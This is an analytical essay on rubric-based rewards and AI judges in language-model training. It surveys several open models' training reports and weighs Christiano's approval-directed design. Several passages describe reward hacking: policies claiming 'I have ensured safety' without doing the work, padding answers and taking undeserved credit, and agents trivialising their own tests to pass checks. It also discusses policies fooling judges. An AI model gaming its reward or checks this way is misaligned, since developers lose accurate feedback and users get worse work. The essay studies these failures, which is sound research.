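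### What the "middle ground" lies between

Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a "middle ground" between pass-or-fail checks and preference rankings. Their scale concerns how much a developer can learn from a score. A pass-or-fail check answers one question, and a ranking records that one answer beat another but not why. A rubric gives a separate result for each of several named points. But a signal's place on this scale doesn't show what would make it right or wrong. The warfarin rubric would have the same middle position whether its criteria came from physicians' opinions or from hospital records.

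Three surveys of rubric methods draw finer distinctions: *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* by Shan and Shao (2026), and *The Rules of the Game* (2026).

| Survey | Categories | Basis of the division |
|---|---|---|
| *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* | Output or reasoning steps; one overall score, scores on several dimensions, or yes-or-no items | What the judge grades, and how finely |
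| The same survey | Criteria that rest on the task, on the model's behavior, or on outside knowledge | Where the criteria get their support |
| Shan and Shao | Fixed principles, rubrics for single prompts, self-evolving rubrics | How far the criteria depend on the prompt and on the policy's progress |
| *The Rules of the Game* | Direct generation, contrast between answers, repeated refinement, updating during training | What the rubric writer receives, and how developers check the result |

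Shan and Shao treat a fixed list of principles, such as a constitution, as a probability distribution over possible criteria, P(R), and the rubric for a prompt x as an instance of P(R | x). The constitution and the rubric are then the same kind of object, the first before the prompt is known and the second after. Shan and Shao offer this as a way to organize methods, since most of the systems they survey don't calculate these probabilities.

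*The Rules of the Game* also distinguishes a rubric, which is the standard, from the judge that applies it and from an ordinary reward model, which scores answers by a standard hidden in its weights. The survey calls rubrics an "intermediate layer", which suggests that they aren't an alternative to approval and outcome signals, since a rubric could convey either kind to the policy.

None of these schemes classifies rewards by what would show that a grade is wrong. The division by support comes closest, and it would put the warfarin rubric's criteria in different categories. The criteria on bleeding risk and asking the prescriber rest on outside knowledge, while the one on plain language rests on the task. The rule against recommending a dose without caution could go under outside knowledge if the writer took it from a guideline, or under behavior if the writer added it after watching policies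 make that mistake. Its wording, and therefore the reward, would be the same in both cases.

### Conformity to a written standard

The best case for a third kind is that the judge measures how well an answer conforms to a written standard, as a language model reads that standard. The judge has to follow that text, while an approver may take anything into account. Unlike an outcome signal, the judge's grade doesn't depend on a later event. Jia, Yang and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that the reward for tasks without checkable answers should not be a learned function inside a judge, and they treat the problem as one of generalizing from principles.

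An examiner with a mark scheme works in a similar way. She may have to give full marks to an answer she finds dull, or withhold a mark from one she admires if it omits a listed point. A student who appeals has to show that the answer contains what the scheme requires. Evidence that another teacher liked the answer, or that the student later became an excellent doctor, would not help.

A rubric grade can be correct in this sense but wrong as a sign of approval and as a forecast of results. When the judge in the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench failed replies for not giving Brazilian emergency numbers, it applied the criterion as written. But the criterion's author would surely have approved of the Japanese number, and a patient who called it would have reached an ambulance.

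*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* has some experimental evidence that conformity, preference and usefulness can diverge, so a developer who measures one can't assume the others. The researchers trained one small model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to apply them. Extra reinforcement learning for the rubric writer made its rubrics better at picking the answer that people preferred, but the rubrics agreed less with those of experts. Better preference accuracy also didn't guarantee useful training. Among the rival rubric systems that compare answers in pairs, the most accurate one produced a policy that asserted it had followed instructions but scored lower than before training on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Agreement with experts' rubrics is only agreement between two written standards, so the study doesn't show which standard was better.

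### Where a standard gets its authority

Developers choose a rubric for training a medical model because they expect answers that follow it to help patients or because physicians endorse it. On this view, the rubric matters only for those reasons, so conformity to it is an indirect signal of outcome or approval.

Calling conformity a separate kind of signal could also hide where the standard came from. Shan and Shao warn that rubrics can build cultural, political or institutional biases into formal criteria that people treat as objective standards. They also warn that vague criteria and choices about how to combine scores can hide whose values dominate. For example, a score of 12/14 looks neutral, but somebody decided that a bleeding warning is worth 5 points and plain language 2.

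Conformity to a rubric can be its own category even if its authority comes from something else, because the reason for using a measure differs from what it measures. Legislators set a speed limit to prevent deaths, but whether a driver broke it depends only on the car's speed and the posted limit, so a driver who endangered nobody can still have broken it. Approval also gets its authority from something else, since we care about a physician's approval largely because we expect physicians to know what helps patients. If this ruled out conformity as a category, it would rule out approval as well.

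I find nothing wrong with this reply as an account of what the number measures, but it is less helpful to a developer whose rubric rewards bad answers. Knowing that the answers conform to the rubric gives the developer no reason to change anything. The developer needs someone's disapproval or a bad result to see that there is a problem.

### What a third kind would have to show

A new category is worth having if it changes what a developer expects or does. To qualify, conformity would need an input that approval and outcome signals lack, a way of failing that they don't share, and a remedy that wouldn't work for them.

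The rubric's text is plausibly a separate input to the grade. If a developer deletes the criterion on plain language, the scores change, although no physician has changed their mind and no patient's health is different. But the text often doesn't determine the grade on its own. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has several judges apply the same rubric and uses their combined grades as the training reward, with the spread between their grades as part of the signal. If the text alone determined the grade, there would be no spread. Shan and Shao cite work on broad qualities such as helpfulness, where automatic grades agreed only moderately with human consensus (a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1), even when the rubric described each level of performance.

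A judge that gives an overall rating without a rubric has no written standard beyond its general instructions. So even if conformity to a written standard is a third kind of signal, it doesn't cover every AI-judge reward on a finished answer.

A written standard typically fails when an answer satisfies its words but defeats its purpose. Shan and Shao call this linguistic reward hacking, and one of their examples is a policy that writes "I have ensured safety" without doing the work. They treat the general tendency to over-optimize a measure as established, but present linguistic reward hacking as their own synthesis of the literature. Unlike a careless grader's mistake, this failure can occur even when the judge reads every word correctly. It explains the second of the two failures in rubric training, where the judge was right and the answers still got worse. We can tell that an answer defeated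 the rubric's purpose only from what the rubric writer intended or how the answer affected readers.

Shan and Shao also describe a failure that they call semantic drift, in which a criterion keeps its wording while its meaning shifts during training. They propose to measure it for each criterion on a fixed set of answers:

drift = 1 − (correlation between the judge's scores now and its scores at the start)

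They have not validated this measure, and it seems to suit only some systems. If the judge's weights never change, its scores for the same answers will hardly change, and the drift will stay near zero even while the policy may be learning to write new answers that the judge scores wrongly. The measure would detect changes in the judge, but in the training runs with undeserved credit, the judge stayed fixed and the policy changed.

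Fixing a bad standard means rewriting it, which is different from asking an approver to look again or collecting data on patients. Researchers have used deliberately poor answers that met every criterion to revise and improve rubrics. But another model first had to judge those answers to be poor. Conformity to a standard therefore has its own remedy, though finding out that the standard is bad still depends on approval or results.

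### Sorting the warfarin criteria

Another approach is to ask what could show that a criterion doesn't belong in the rubric. The warfarin criteria then fall into four groups.

| Criterion | Kind | What could show that it is wrong | Share of the weight | Share of the spread among answers A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | Matter of fact | Research finding that the drugs don't increase bleeding | 5/14 (36%) | 11% |
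| Advises asking the prescriber first | Professional norm | A change in what the profession expects | 3/14 (21%) | 33% |
| Uses plain language | Reader's judgment | Patients who value something else in a reply | 2/14 (14%) | 13% |
| Avoids recommending a dose without caution | Norm justified by consequences | Evidence that such recommendations do no harm | 4/14 (29%) | 43% |

The last column uses the four answers to the warfarin question from the first training example. They scored 12, 14, 9 and 5 points, which differ from the mean of 10 by 2, 4, −1 and −5. For each criterion, I multiplied the points each answer earned by that answer's difference from the mean and added the results. The bleeding criterion gave 5 points to every answer except C, so its total is 5 × 2 + 5 × 4 + 0 × (−1) + 5 × (−5) = 5. The totals for the four criteria add up to 46, so the bleeding criterion's share is 5/46,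 or about 11%.

So the criterion with the greatest weight did the least to separate these answers, because D, the worst answer, met it and the higher-scoring C did not. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, describes the same problem in rubric training, where policies already meet many important criteria or can't yet meet them at all, and the criteria that distinguish answers are often not those with the largest weights. Its method, POW3R, adjusts the weights during training according to how much answers differ on each criterion, while keeping the human weights as the overall objective.

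This makes it difficult to classify the reward as a whole, even by its largest part. Suppose that after some training every reply states the risk, refers the patient to the prescriber and avoids the dose. Only the plain-language score still varies, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even small differences in that score produce full-sized advantages. A reward that put 14% of its weight on a reader's judgment would now train the policy on that judgment alone, with the rubric unchanged.

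The kind of criterion also doesn't determine how the judge reaches its verdict. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports on 671 web-development tasks, each with a checklist that averaged 25.9 items. Functional items made up 37.7% of the total, and the rest covered content, visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical quality. Whether a form rejects an invalid entry is a matter of fact. But the judge received only the source code and screenshots, and reading code isn't a reliable way to tell how a program behaves when it runs, so its verdict on the form was an opinion about a factual question. A developer needs to know both what would justify the criterion and what evidence the judge had when applying it.

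### How a story rubric would sort

Suppose the prompt asks for a story of at most 500 words, in the second person, for readers aged 12 to 14, with a surprising ending. A rubric might contain these criteria:

- stays within 500 words (a matter of fact that a program can settle)
- addresses the reader as "you" throughout (a matter of fact that a judge can settle by reading)
- starts a new paragraph for each speaker (a professional norm among publishers)
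- avoids describing methods of self-harm (a norm justified by consequences)
- has an ending that surprises and still fits the characters (a reader's judgment)
- uses vivid language (a reader's judgment)

The warfarin rubric contains a fact about two drugs, which researchers established by studying patients. The facts in the story rubric are only about the story. Few editors would call a story good just because it met the first four criteria, so a sensible rubric writer would put most of the weight on the last two. The reward would then be mostly approval.

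Judges are also likely to be least accurate on those criteria. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on LitBench, which contains 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit with a known human preference. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the human preference 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect disagreement among readers, which no judge could remove.

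Developers can shift the mix without intending to. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a prompt for writing rubrics, with instructions to set clear pass-or-fail boundaries, avoid vague words such as "good", and prefer objective checks. This is sensible advice for getting consistent grades, but for a story it favors checking the word limit over judging the ending.

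A rubric reward can also depend on the software that computes it. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge gives each item of a writing rubric a whole-number score, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum. If the scoring fails, the program assigns a reward of 0.4, so the policy learns from a number that has nothing to do with the quality of the text.

### When a rubric becomes a program

Some developers already choose a method for each criterion. *LexReward* (2026), a system for training models on legal writing, scores style with fixed rules calibrated against a collection of high-quality legal texts, and uses a judge for criteria that depend on the question. Even style, which might seem the most subjective part of a legal text, is scored by measured similarity to a set of examples, though the score still reflects the taste of whoever chose them.

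*Codifying the Judge* (2026) goes further and replaces most of the judge's work with code. Huang, Qiu and Sala had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 Python programs from ten rubrics, then kept the most accurate ones for each dataset. On five sets of paired answers, the chosen programs picked the preferred answer 78.11% of the time on average, compared with 85.72% for the best language model judge, GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The programs ran about 50 times faster than mid-sized judges. The system could pass a pair to a language model when the programs' confidence was low.

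One of the programs turns a rubric's criterion of logical coherence into a score. It compares the words in different parts of the answer, adds a measure of whether the topic stays the same, and subtracts points for signs of contradiction or an abrupt end. The language model that wrote the program also chose how much each part counts. An answer that repeats the same words in every paragraph could score well on many of these parts without being coherent.

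Compiling the warfarin rubric would raise similar problems. A program that looked for "bleed" would miss answer A's warning of "gastrointestinal haemorrhage", lowering A's score from 12 points to 7. The same program would give 5 points to a reply that says ibuprofen does not cause bleeding. A longer list of words would fix the first error, but fixing the second would require the program to work out what the sentence means.

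Compiling a criterion into a program replaces judgment with a mechanical check. The verdict no longer varies between readings, and anyone can inspect the code. But the grade is no closer to an observed consequence, because the program still examines only the text. The model still exercises discretion once, when it writes the program. This makes a compiled rubric the clearest example of conformity as a separate kind of signal, since the standard determines the score without a reader's judgment. However, the standard is now the code, which may differ from the criterion that a physician or editor endorsed.

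Chauhan (2026), in *Compiling the Subjective*, reports on a method that trains policies with rewards computed by code. For each prompt, a coding model turns the rubric into a Python scoring function. The trained policy scored 70.05 on creative-writing benchmarks, compared with 72.72 when a language model supplied the rewards, and training took less than half the time. This account is second-hand, but the small gap suggests that code can capture much of what the language model was rewarding. A policy can still learn what the program counts, so Chauhan's description of running the code as "non-hackable" is true only in the sense that a policy can't persuade a program to give it a better score. Chauhan also notes that the researchers had not tested how well code captures qualities such as empathy.

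The system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, whose judge runs programs only for some criteria, also sorts criteria by how binding they are. The rubric writer labels each criterion as a hard rule, which an acceptable answer must meet, or a principle, which an answer can meet to some degree. In the training data, 56% of criteria were hard rules. A hard rule earns 0 or 1 and a principle earns 0 to 100, and the final score is

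S = number of hard rules met + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles)

The second term is always less than 1, so style can never make up for a broken rule. If the warfarin rubric treated plain language as its only principle, a perfectly plain reply that broke one of the three rules would score at most 2.99, and a reply that met all three would score at least 3. Sorting the criteria thus changes how the reward combines them. The drawback here is that every hard rule counts the same, so if one reply omits only the bleeding risk and another omits only the prescriber, the plainer one scores higher.

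## Has approval-directed training been displaced?

Human ratings of single replies are largely no longer the main training signal, at least in the open models whose developers describe their training in detail. Training still relies on judgment, because language models now grade many of the answers that no program can check. These developers do not describe using Christiano's approval-directed design, so there was little of it to displace.

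"Displaced" can mean that people no longer rate answers, that human judgment no longer shapes the policy, or that rewards now depend on outcomes. Evidence of one change is easy to mistake for evidence of another. Suppose a company stops paying people to rate chatbot replies about warfarin and has a model grade the replies against a physician's rubric. The raters are gone, but the physician's judgment still shapes the policy, and the reward still doesn't depend on what happens to any patient.

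### What Karpathy said about 2025

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that at the start of that year every lab built its models in roughly three stages: pretraining on a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training on verifiable rewards then became "the de facto new major stage to add to this mix". He thus describes it as adding to human feedback training, not replacing it. He says the new stage used computing power that labs had meant to spend on pretraining.

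Human feedback probably shrank as a share of training, since Karpathy calls the older fine-tuning stages short and computationally minor next to the new one. He doesn't suggest that labs dropped it. Elsewhere in the review, his list of what shapes language models still includes human approval of single replies, in the form of votes on LM Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

He attributes the growth of the new stage to verifiable rewards being "objective (non-gameable)", which lets developers train against them for much longer. In several of the rubric experiments, answers stopped improving after a few hundred steps while the judge's score kept rising, which supports the contrast. But "non-gameable" is too strong, because in the MONA experiment, agents that wrote their own tests gamed a mechanical check by making the tests trivial.

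*OpenReward* (2025), a paper on training AI judges, comes closer to claiming a replacement. It credits verifiable rewards with reducing "dependence on subjective human preferences" and describes a growing body of research that uses them to train the judges. For example, a developer who already knows which of two warfarin replies is better might use a mechanical check to reward a judge for picking it. The policy would then be trained on the judge's opinion of new replies for which nobody has an answer key.

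### What Silver and Sutton forecast

Silver and Sutton are the main source of the claim that results will replace judgment. In 2025 they predicted that agents' rewards would come from experience of the environment rather than from "human prejudgement", and added that the transition might already have started. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. There is no such checker for medical advice or short stories.

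Silver and Sutton also give people a role in their forecast. In the system they sketch, a user asks for help with fitness, and a reward function combines heart rate, sleep and step counts to suit that goal. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the developer uses those reports to adjust the reward function. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the top-level goal, with the measurements beneath it. This would still move away from approval signals, because users would give their opinion after living with the results.

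Silver has since recommended the idea for "areas where mistakes are small", on a panel reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025). Another panelist, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, described an agent steering the proton beam at the Large Hadron Collider, where one wrong move could melt the beam pipe. Bad advice to a patient on warfarin could also do serious harm, by causing major bleeding. By Silver's criterion, medical advice is a poor place to learn by trial and error, and developers there are likely to keep relying on judgments made in advance.

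Neither Karpathy nor Silver and Sutton discuss Christiano's approval-directed design. The decline in human ratings doesn't count against it because, despite its name, the design never required the overseer to rate anything in person. Research on a related idea also continues. MONA (2025) rewards an action according to an overseer's forecast of its usefulness.

### What open developers reward

Three technical reports show how far practice has moved. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as its models. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which doesn't. *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe large open models from two Chinese companies.

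| Source of the reward | *Olmo 3* | *GLM-5* | *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | Math, code and explicit instructions: 79.6% of prompts for Think, 71.0% for Instruct | Software, terminal and search tasks; fixed rules for some qualities of chat replies | Tasks that are easy to verify |
| Judge with a reference answer | Chat questions with known answers: about 13.6% and 18.1% | Possibly part of math and science | Not specified |
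| Judge with a rubric | None | Not specified | Tasks that are hard to verify |
| Judge with neither | Open-ended chat: about 6.8% and 10.9% | Possibly part of general chat | Not specified |
| Preference model | None in reinforcement learning | Apparently part of general chat | Dropped |

The percentages for Olmo 3 are based on the prompt counts for each dataset, which total 104,869 for Think and 171,950 for Instruct. The split between the two kinds of chat prompt is an inference. Two of the three chat datasets come with reference answers, and the third, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, apparently doesn't. Qwen3 32B, an open model, judges the replies for all three, rating each from 0 to 1.

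A model still judges the replies to about a fifth of the Think prompts and nearly three-tenths of the Instruct prompts. Mechanical checks score the rest, but most of them compare a reply with an answer key or a stated constraint rather than measure its consequences.

The share of prompts graded by a judge also doesn't measure how much the judge influences the policy. The Olmo 3 training discards any group of answers that all get the same score, since the policy would learn nothing from them. Pass-or-fail checks produce many such groups, while a judge that can give any number between 0 and 1 produces few, so judge-graded prompts are probably kept more often. But the training also doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so groups with more widely spread scores get larger advantages. If half the answers in a group pass a test, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, whereas four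 replies that a judge scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 get advantages of −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. The prompt counts don't show which effect is larger.

Olmo 3 Think does without human raters even in a training stage that once relied on them. Before reinforcement learning, it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, and the developers assume that the larger model's answer is better. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter development model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9. Training it only to imitate the preferred answers lowered the score to 64.5.

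Training mostly with mechanical checks doesn't reliably improve performance on tasks that have no such check. The developers extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on a hard test of instruction following and from 72.5 to 78.1 on a math competition, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat replies. Nobody isolated the cause, and the first round of reinforcement learning had slightly improved the smaller Think model on AlpacaEval. Still, the drop is a reason for developers to keep some reward for open-ended replies.

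### When the policy is its own judge

For tasks that are hard to verify, developers traditionally trained a reward model on many human annotations to output one number. *DeepSeek-V4* contains the clearest statement that a developer has dropped this method. DeepSeek writes that it will "dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models". It instead uses rubric-guided data and a judge that reasons about the answer before scoring it.

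DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge, training one network both to write answers and to grade them. It says this needs only a small set of human annotations because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. It also says the scoring is very robust, but in its description of the method it argues for this without comparing the model with a separate judge.

Christiano's design allows an agent to oversee its more powerful successor, so using a model as overseer does not in itself depart from that design. But a network that grades its own work is likely to have the same blind spots as judge that it had when answering. If the policy doesn't know that aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding, it may recommend aspirin to the warfarin patient and then, as judge, find nothing wrong with the advice. A separate judge might catch the mistake, and a rubric that mentions other painkillers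 would expose it.

The final DeepSeek-V4 model doesn't learn directly from these grades. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its own field, and then trains a single model to imitate them. The quantity it minimizes is

loss = sum over specialists of (weight × divergence between the final model's word probabilities and the specialist's)

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every possible next word. In this last stage, neither a judge nor a program rewards the model. It learns the behavior they rewarded in the specialists, to the extent that it copies the specialists well. GLM-5's training ends with a similar stage, in which the model imitates its own earlier versions to recover skills it lost during training. Counting reward types therefore describes only part of how either model was trained.

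### How the word "outcome" can mislead

GLM-5's developers train it with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. In the reasoning stage, which covers math, science, code and tool use in roughly equal parts, they assign "judge models or evaluation systems" to produce what they call binary outcome rewards. Some of those rewards come from a program and some from a model's judgment, but the developers don't give the proportions. Counting them all as outcome signals would overstate how much training has moved away from judgment.

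In the conversation stage, *GLM-5* combines fixed rules, generative judges and "outcome reward models". The developers say that the outcome reward models give steadier scores than the generative judges but are easier to exploit through superficial patterns. That description fits ordinary reward models that give a complete reply one number. The outcome reward models also help train qualities such as empathy and good writing. Such a model scoring a warfarin reply would be outcome-based only in the sense that it graded the finished text.

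Human experts still contribute to GLM-5 by writing replies that serve as examples of style and quality. The developers include these replies because training only on model-written answers tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. People who once chose between two replies may now write examples instead.

### Agents, research reports and closed models

Some systems for training agents choose the signals separately for each attempt at a task. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each attempt to fixed rules, to rubric scoring or to both. If the rules fail to run, a language model judges the attempt instead. The system converts both rule and rubric rewards to 0 or 1, so the reward the policy receives doesn't indicate whether a program or a judge produced it.

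*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights the parts of its reward for research reports as follows: 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for tool use. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The rubric has the largest weight, but its influence on training also depends on how much the reports differ on each part.

Closed developers have disclosed more about which training methods they use than about how much they use each one. OpenAI acknowledged that graders had accidentally received its models' private reasoning during reinforcement learning. This confirms that it uses automated graders at that stage, but doesn't show what share of the training they supply or how many of them use rubrics. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's rule-based rewards show that both companies had replaced some human ratings with model judgments by 2024, but those papers describe older models.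 Karpathy's summary covers "all labs" but gives no figures. So it is plausible that verifiable rewards have become the main signal for the most capable models, but there is much less evidence for this than for the same claim about Olmo 3.

### The claims against the classifications

Whether an AI judge's grade is evidence that approval-directed training has been displaced depends partly on what kind of signal the grade is. The table covers only tasks where a judge supplies the reward. In math and code, mechanical checks have mostly taken over. If matching an answer key counts as a result, then results have replaced judgment there.

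| Claim | If the grade is approval passed through a model | If the grade is a stand-in for outcomes | If the grade measures conformity to a written standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of single replies are no longer the main signal | Mostly true: a model does the rating, though people's judgment enters through rubrics and reference answers | Mostly true: a prediction of results takes the place of the rating | Mostly true: a text written in advance takes the place of the rating |
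| Results have replaced judgment, whether by people or models | False: the grade is itself a judgment | Unproven: the grade would have to keep tracking results during training | Mostly false: judgment has moved from the reply to the writing of the rubric |
| Developers have abandoned the approval-directed design | Unsupported: they never reported adopting it, and judgment before consequences survives | Unsupported, but training is further from the design, because a bad result would overrule the overseer | Unsupported, but training is further from the design, because the overseer is bound by the rubric's wording |

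The classification hardly matters for the claim about human ratings, because a language model isn't a person under any classification, but it matters most for the claim that results have replaced judgment. Someone who treats the warfarin reply's 12/14 as a forecast of patients' health can describe rubric training as a step toward results. The evidence from Nairobi doesn't establish that such scores predict health, because better grades there came without a clear improvement in patients' health, and nobody trained a model on those grades.

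On all three views, the judge grades a reply before anyone uses it. Calling the grade a stand-in for outcomes changes what counts as an error in the grade, but the policy still learns from a judgment made before the reply is used. So for open-ended tasks, results would replace judgment only if the training procedure changed, not just the name for the grade.

### The safety benefits Christiano claimed

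If approval survives as a signal, we might expect the safety benefits that Christiano claimed for his design. One is graceful failure, which he describes in his Arbital essay. A small mistake in the ratings leads to careless work rather than to an agent that works against its users. Even if the agent is smarter than its overseer expected, the main drawback is that it can't use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans.

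The rubric experiments partly support this. With lenient or biased judges, small policies learned to pad their answers, praise themselves and claim credit for things they had only implied, which is closer to lazy work than to hostility. But Christiano expected people to notice the mistake quickly. The training judge's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only the score would have thought the run was succeeding. The policies were also too small to do much harm, so they are weak evidence of how a highly capable model would fail.

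Approval direction also lets developers avoid fixing decisions too early. An approval-directed agent that meets an unforeseen situation would respond in whatever way its overseer would most approve of, so nobody has to decide beforehand. In rubric training, by contrast, the physician decides what a good warfarin reply contains before the policy writes one, and the policy's weights no longer change after training. If doctors later learn of a new interaction, the developer can revise the rubric and train again. Christiano imagined an agent that would look for such flaws in its own design if its overseer wanted it to.

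Christiano also wanted the overseer to make the agent stop and ask a real person in high-stakes situations, even when it already knew the answer, so that it would be in the habit of asking when it only thought it knew. The warfarin rubric instead gives 3 points for telling the patient to ask the prescriber. That sends the patient to a human, but the policy still has no way to consult the physician who wrote the rubric.

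The remaining benefit is that an approval-directed agent shouldn't pursue a plan whose steps its overseer would reject. For a single reply, the training already provides something like this, because the policy has no later step to set up. For long agent tasks, where the protection would matter, the training described in published reports relies heavily on mechanical checks of results. Tests that run after the policy has finished changing a program reward the whole run without evaluating the steps. A rubric that covers an agent's conduct along the way, as some of AgentOmnia's appear to, lets the overseer object to a bad step, but a single score for the whole run can still reward a bad step that the rubric doesn't mention.

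### Why rewarding approval does not make an agent approval-directed

A reward only makes some outputs more common than others, and different processes inside the policy can produce the same output. For example, four policies could all write answer B to the warfarin question and score 14/14.

| What produces the reply | If a false statement would fool the judge | In a situation that no rubric covered |
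|---|---|---|
| An estimate of what the physician would approve of after long thought | Leaves the statement out | Estimates the physician's opinion again |
| An estimate of what the judge will give credit for | Includes the statement | Writes what a judge would probably credit |
| Habits formed in training | Depends on the habits | Follows the habits, whether or not they fit |
| An aim of preventing bleeding | Leaves it out, unless it would protect the patient | Does whatever seems likely to prevent bleeding, even if the physician would object |

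Only the policy in the top row is approval-directed. On ordinary prompts, all four earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. When a false statement fools the judge, training favors whichever policy makes it. The policies in the rubric experiments learned to get undeserved credit, but the results don't show whether they were predicting the judge's verdict or had formed habits that happened to raise their reward. Habits seem more likely in models that small.

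Christiano recognized the danger in the second row. He wrote that an agent that maximizes its overseer's ratings might find and take actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake. He proposed applying approval to the agent's thinking too, so that it would make a calculation only if the overseer would approve of making it. Such an agent would not look for errors in the ratings, because the overseer wouldn't approve of the search.

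This solution is hard to apply in current training. Many developers hide the policy's reasoning from the judge so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. The judge therefore can't base the reward on whether the policy reached a good answer for reasons the physician would accept. Letting the judge grade the reasoning would bring training a little closer to Christiano's proposal, but developers might lose a way of detecting deception.

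Christiano was also wary of building agents by searching among black boxes and keeping those that scored well on some measure, because data about approval would be scarce, the developer would have no control over what happened inside the agent, and an agent that earned approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. AI judges ease the shortage of data, since they can produce many verdicts for each prompt, but they don't solve the other two problems. A language model starts from a better position than the agents he had in mind, because it has already learned from human writing roughly what physicians approve of. But reinforcement learning could still make the policy act on what it learns about the judge instead of on that knowledge.

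Christiano also considered the danger that a developer might accidentally specify the wrong overseer, one that approves of actions that look reasonable to the developer but serve some other purpose. He thought this was unlikely because he didn't expect a failed description of a human overseer to produce anything capable enough to do it. His argument is less reassuring for AI judges, which are capable models by design. In DeepSeek-V4, the judge is the same network as the policy. Nothing in the rubric experiments suggests that a judge was pursuing a purpose of its own, and the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued look like careless reading.
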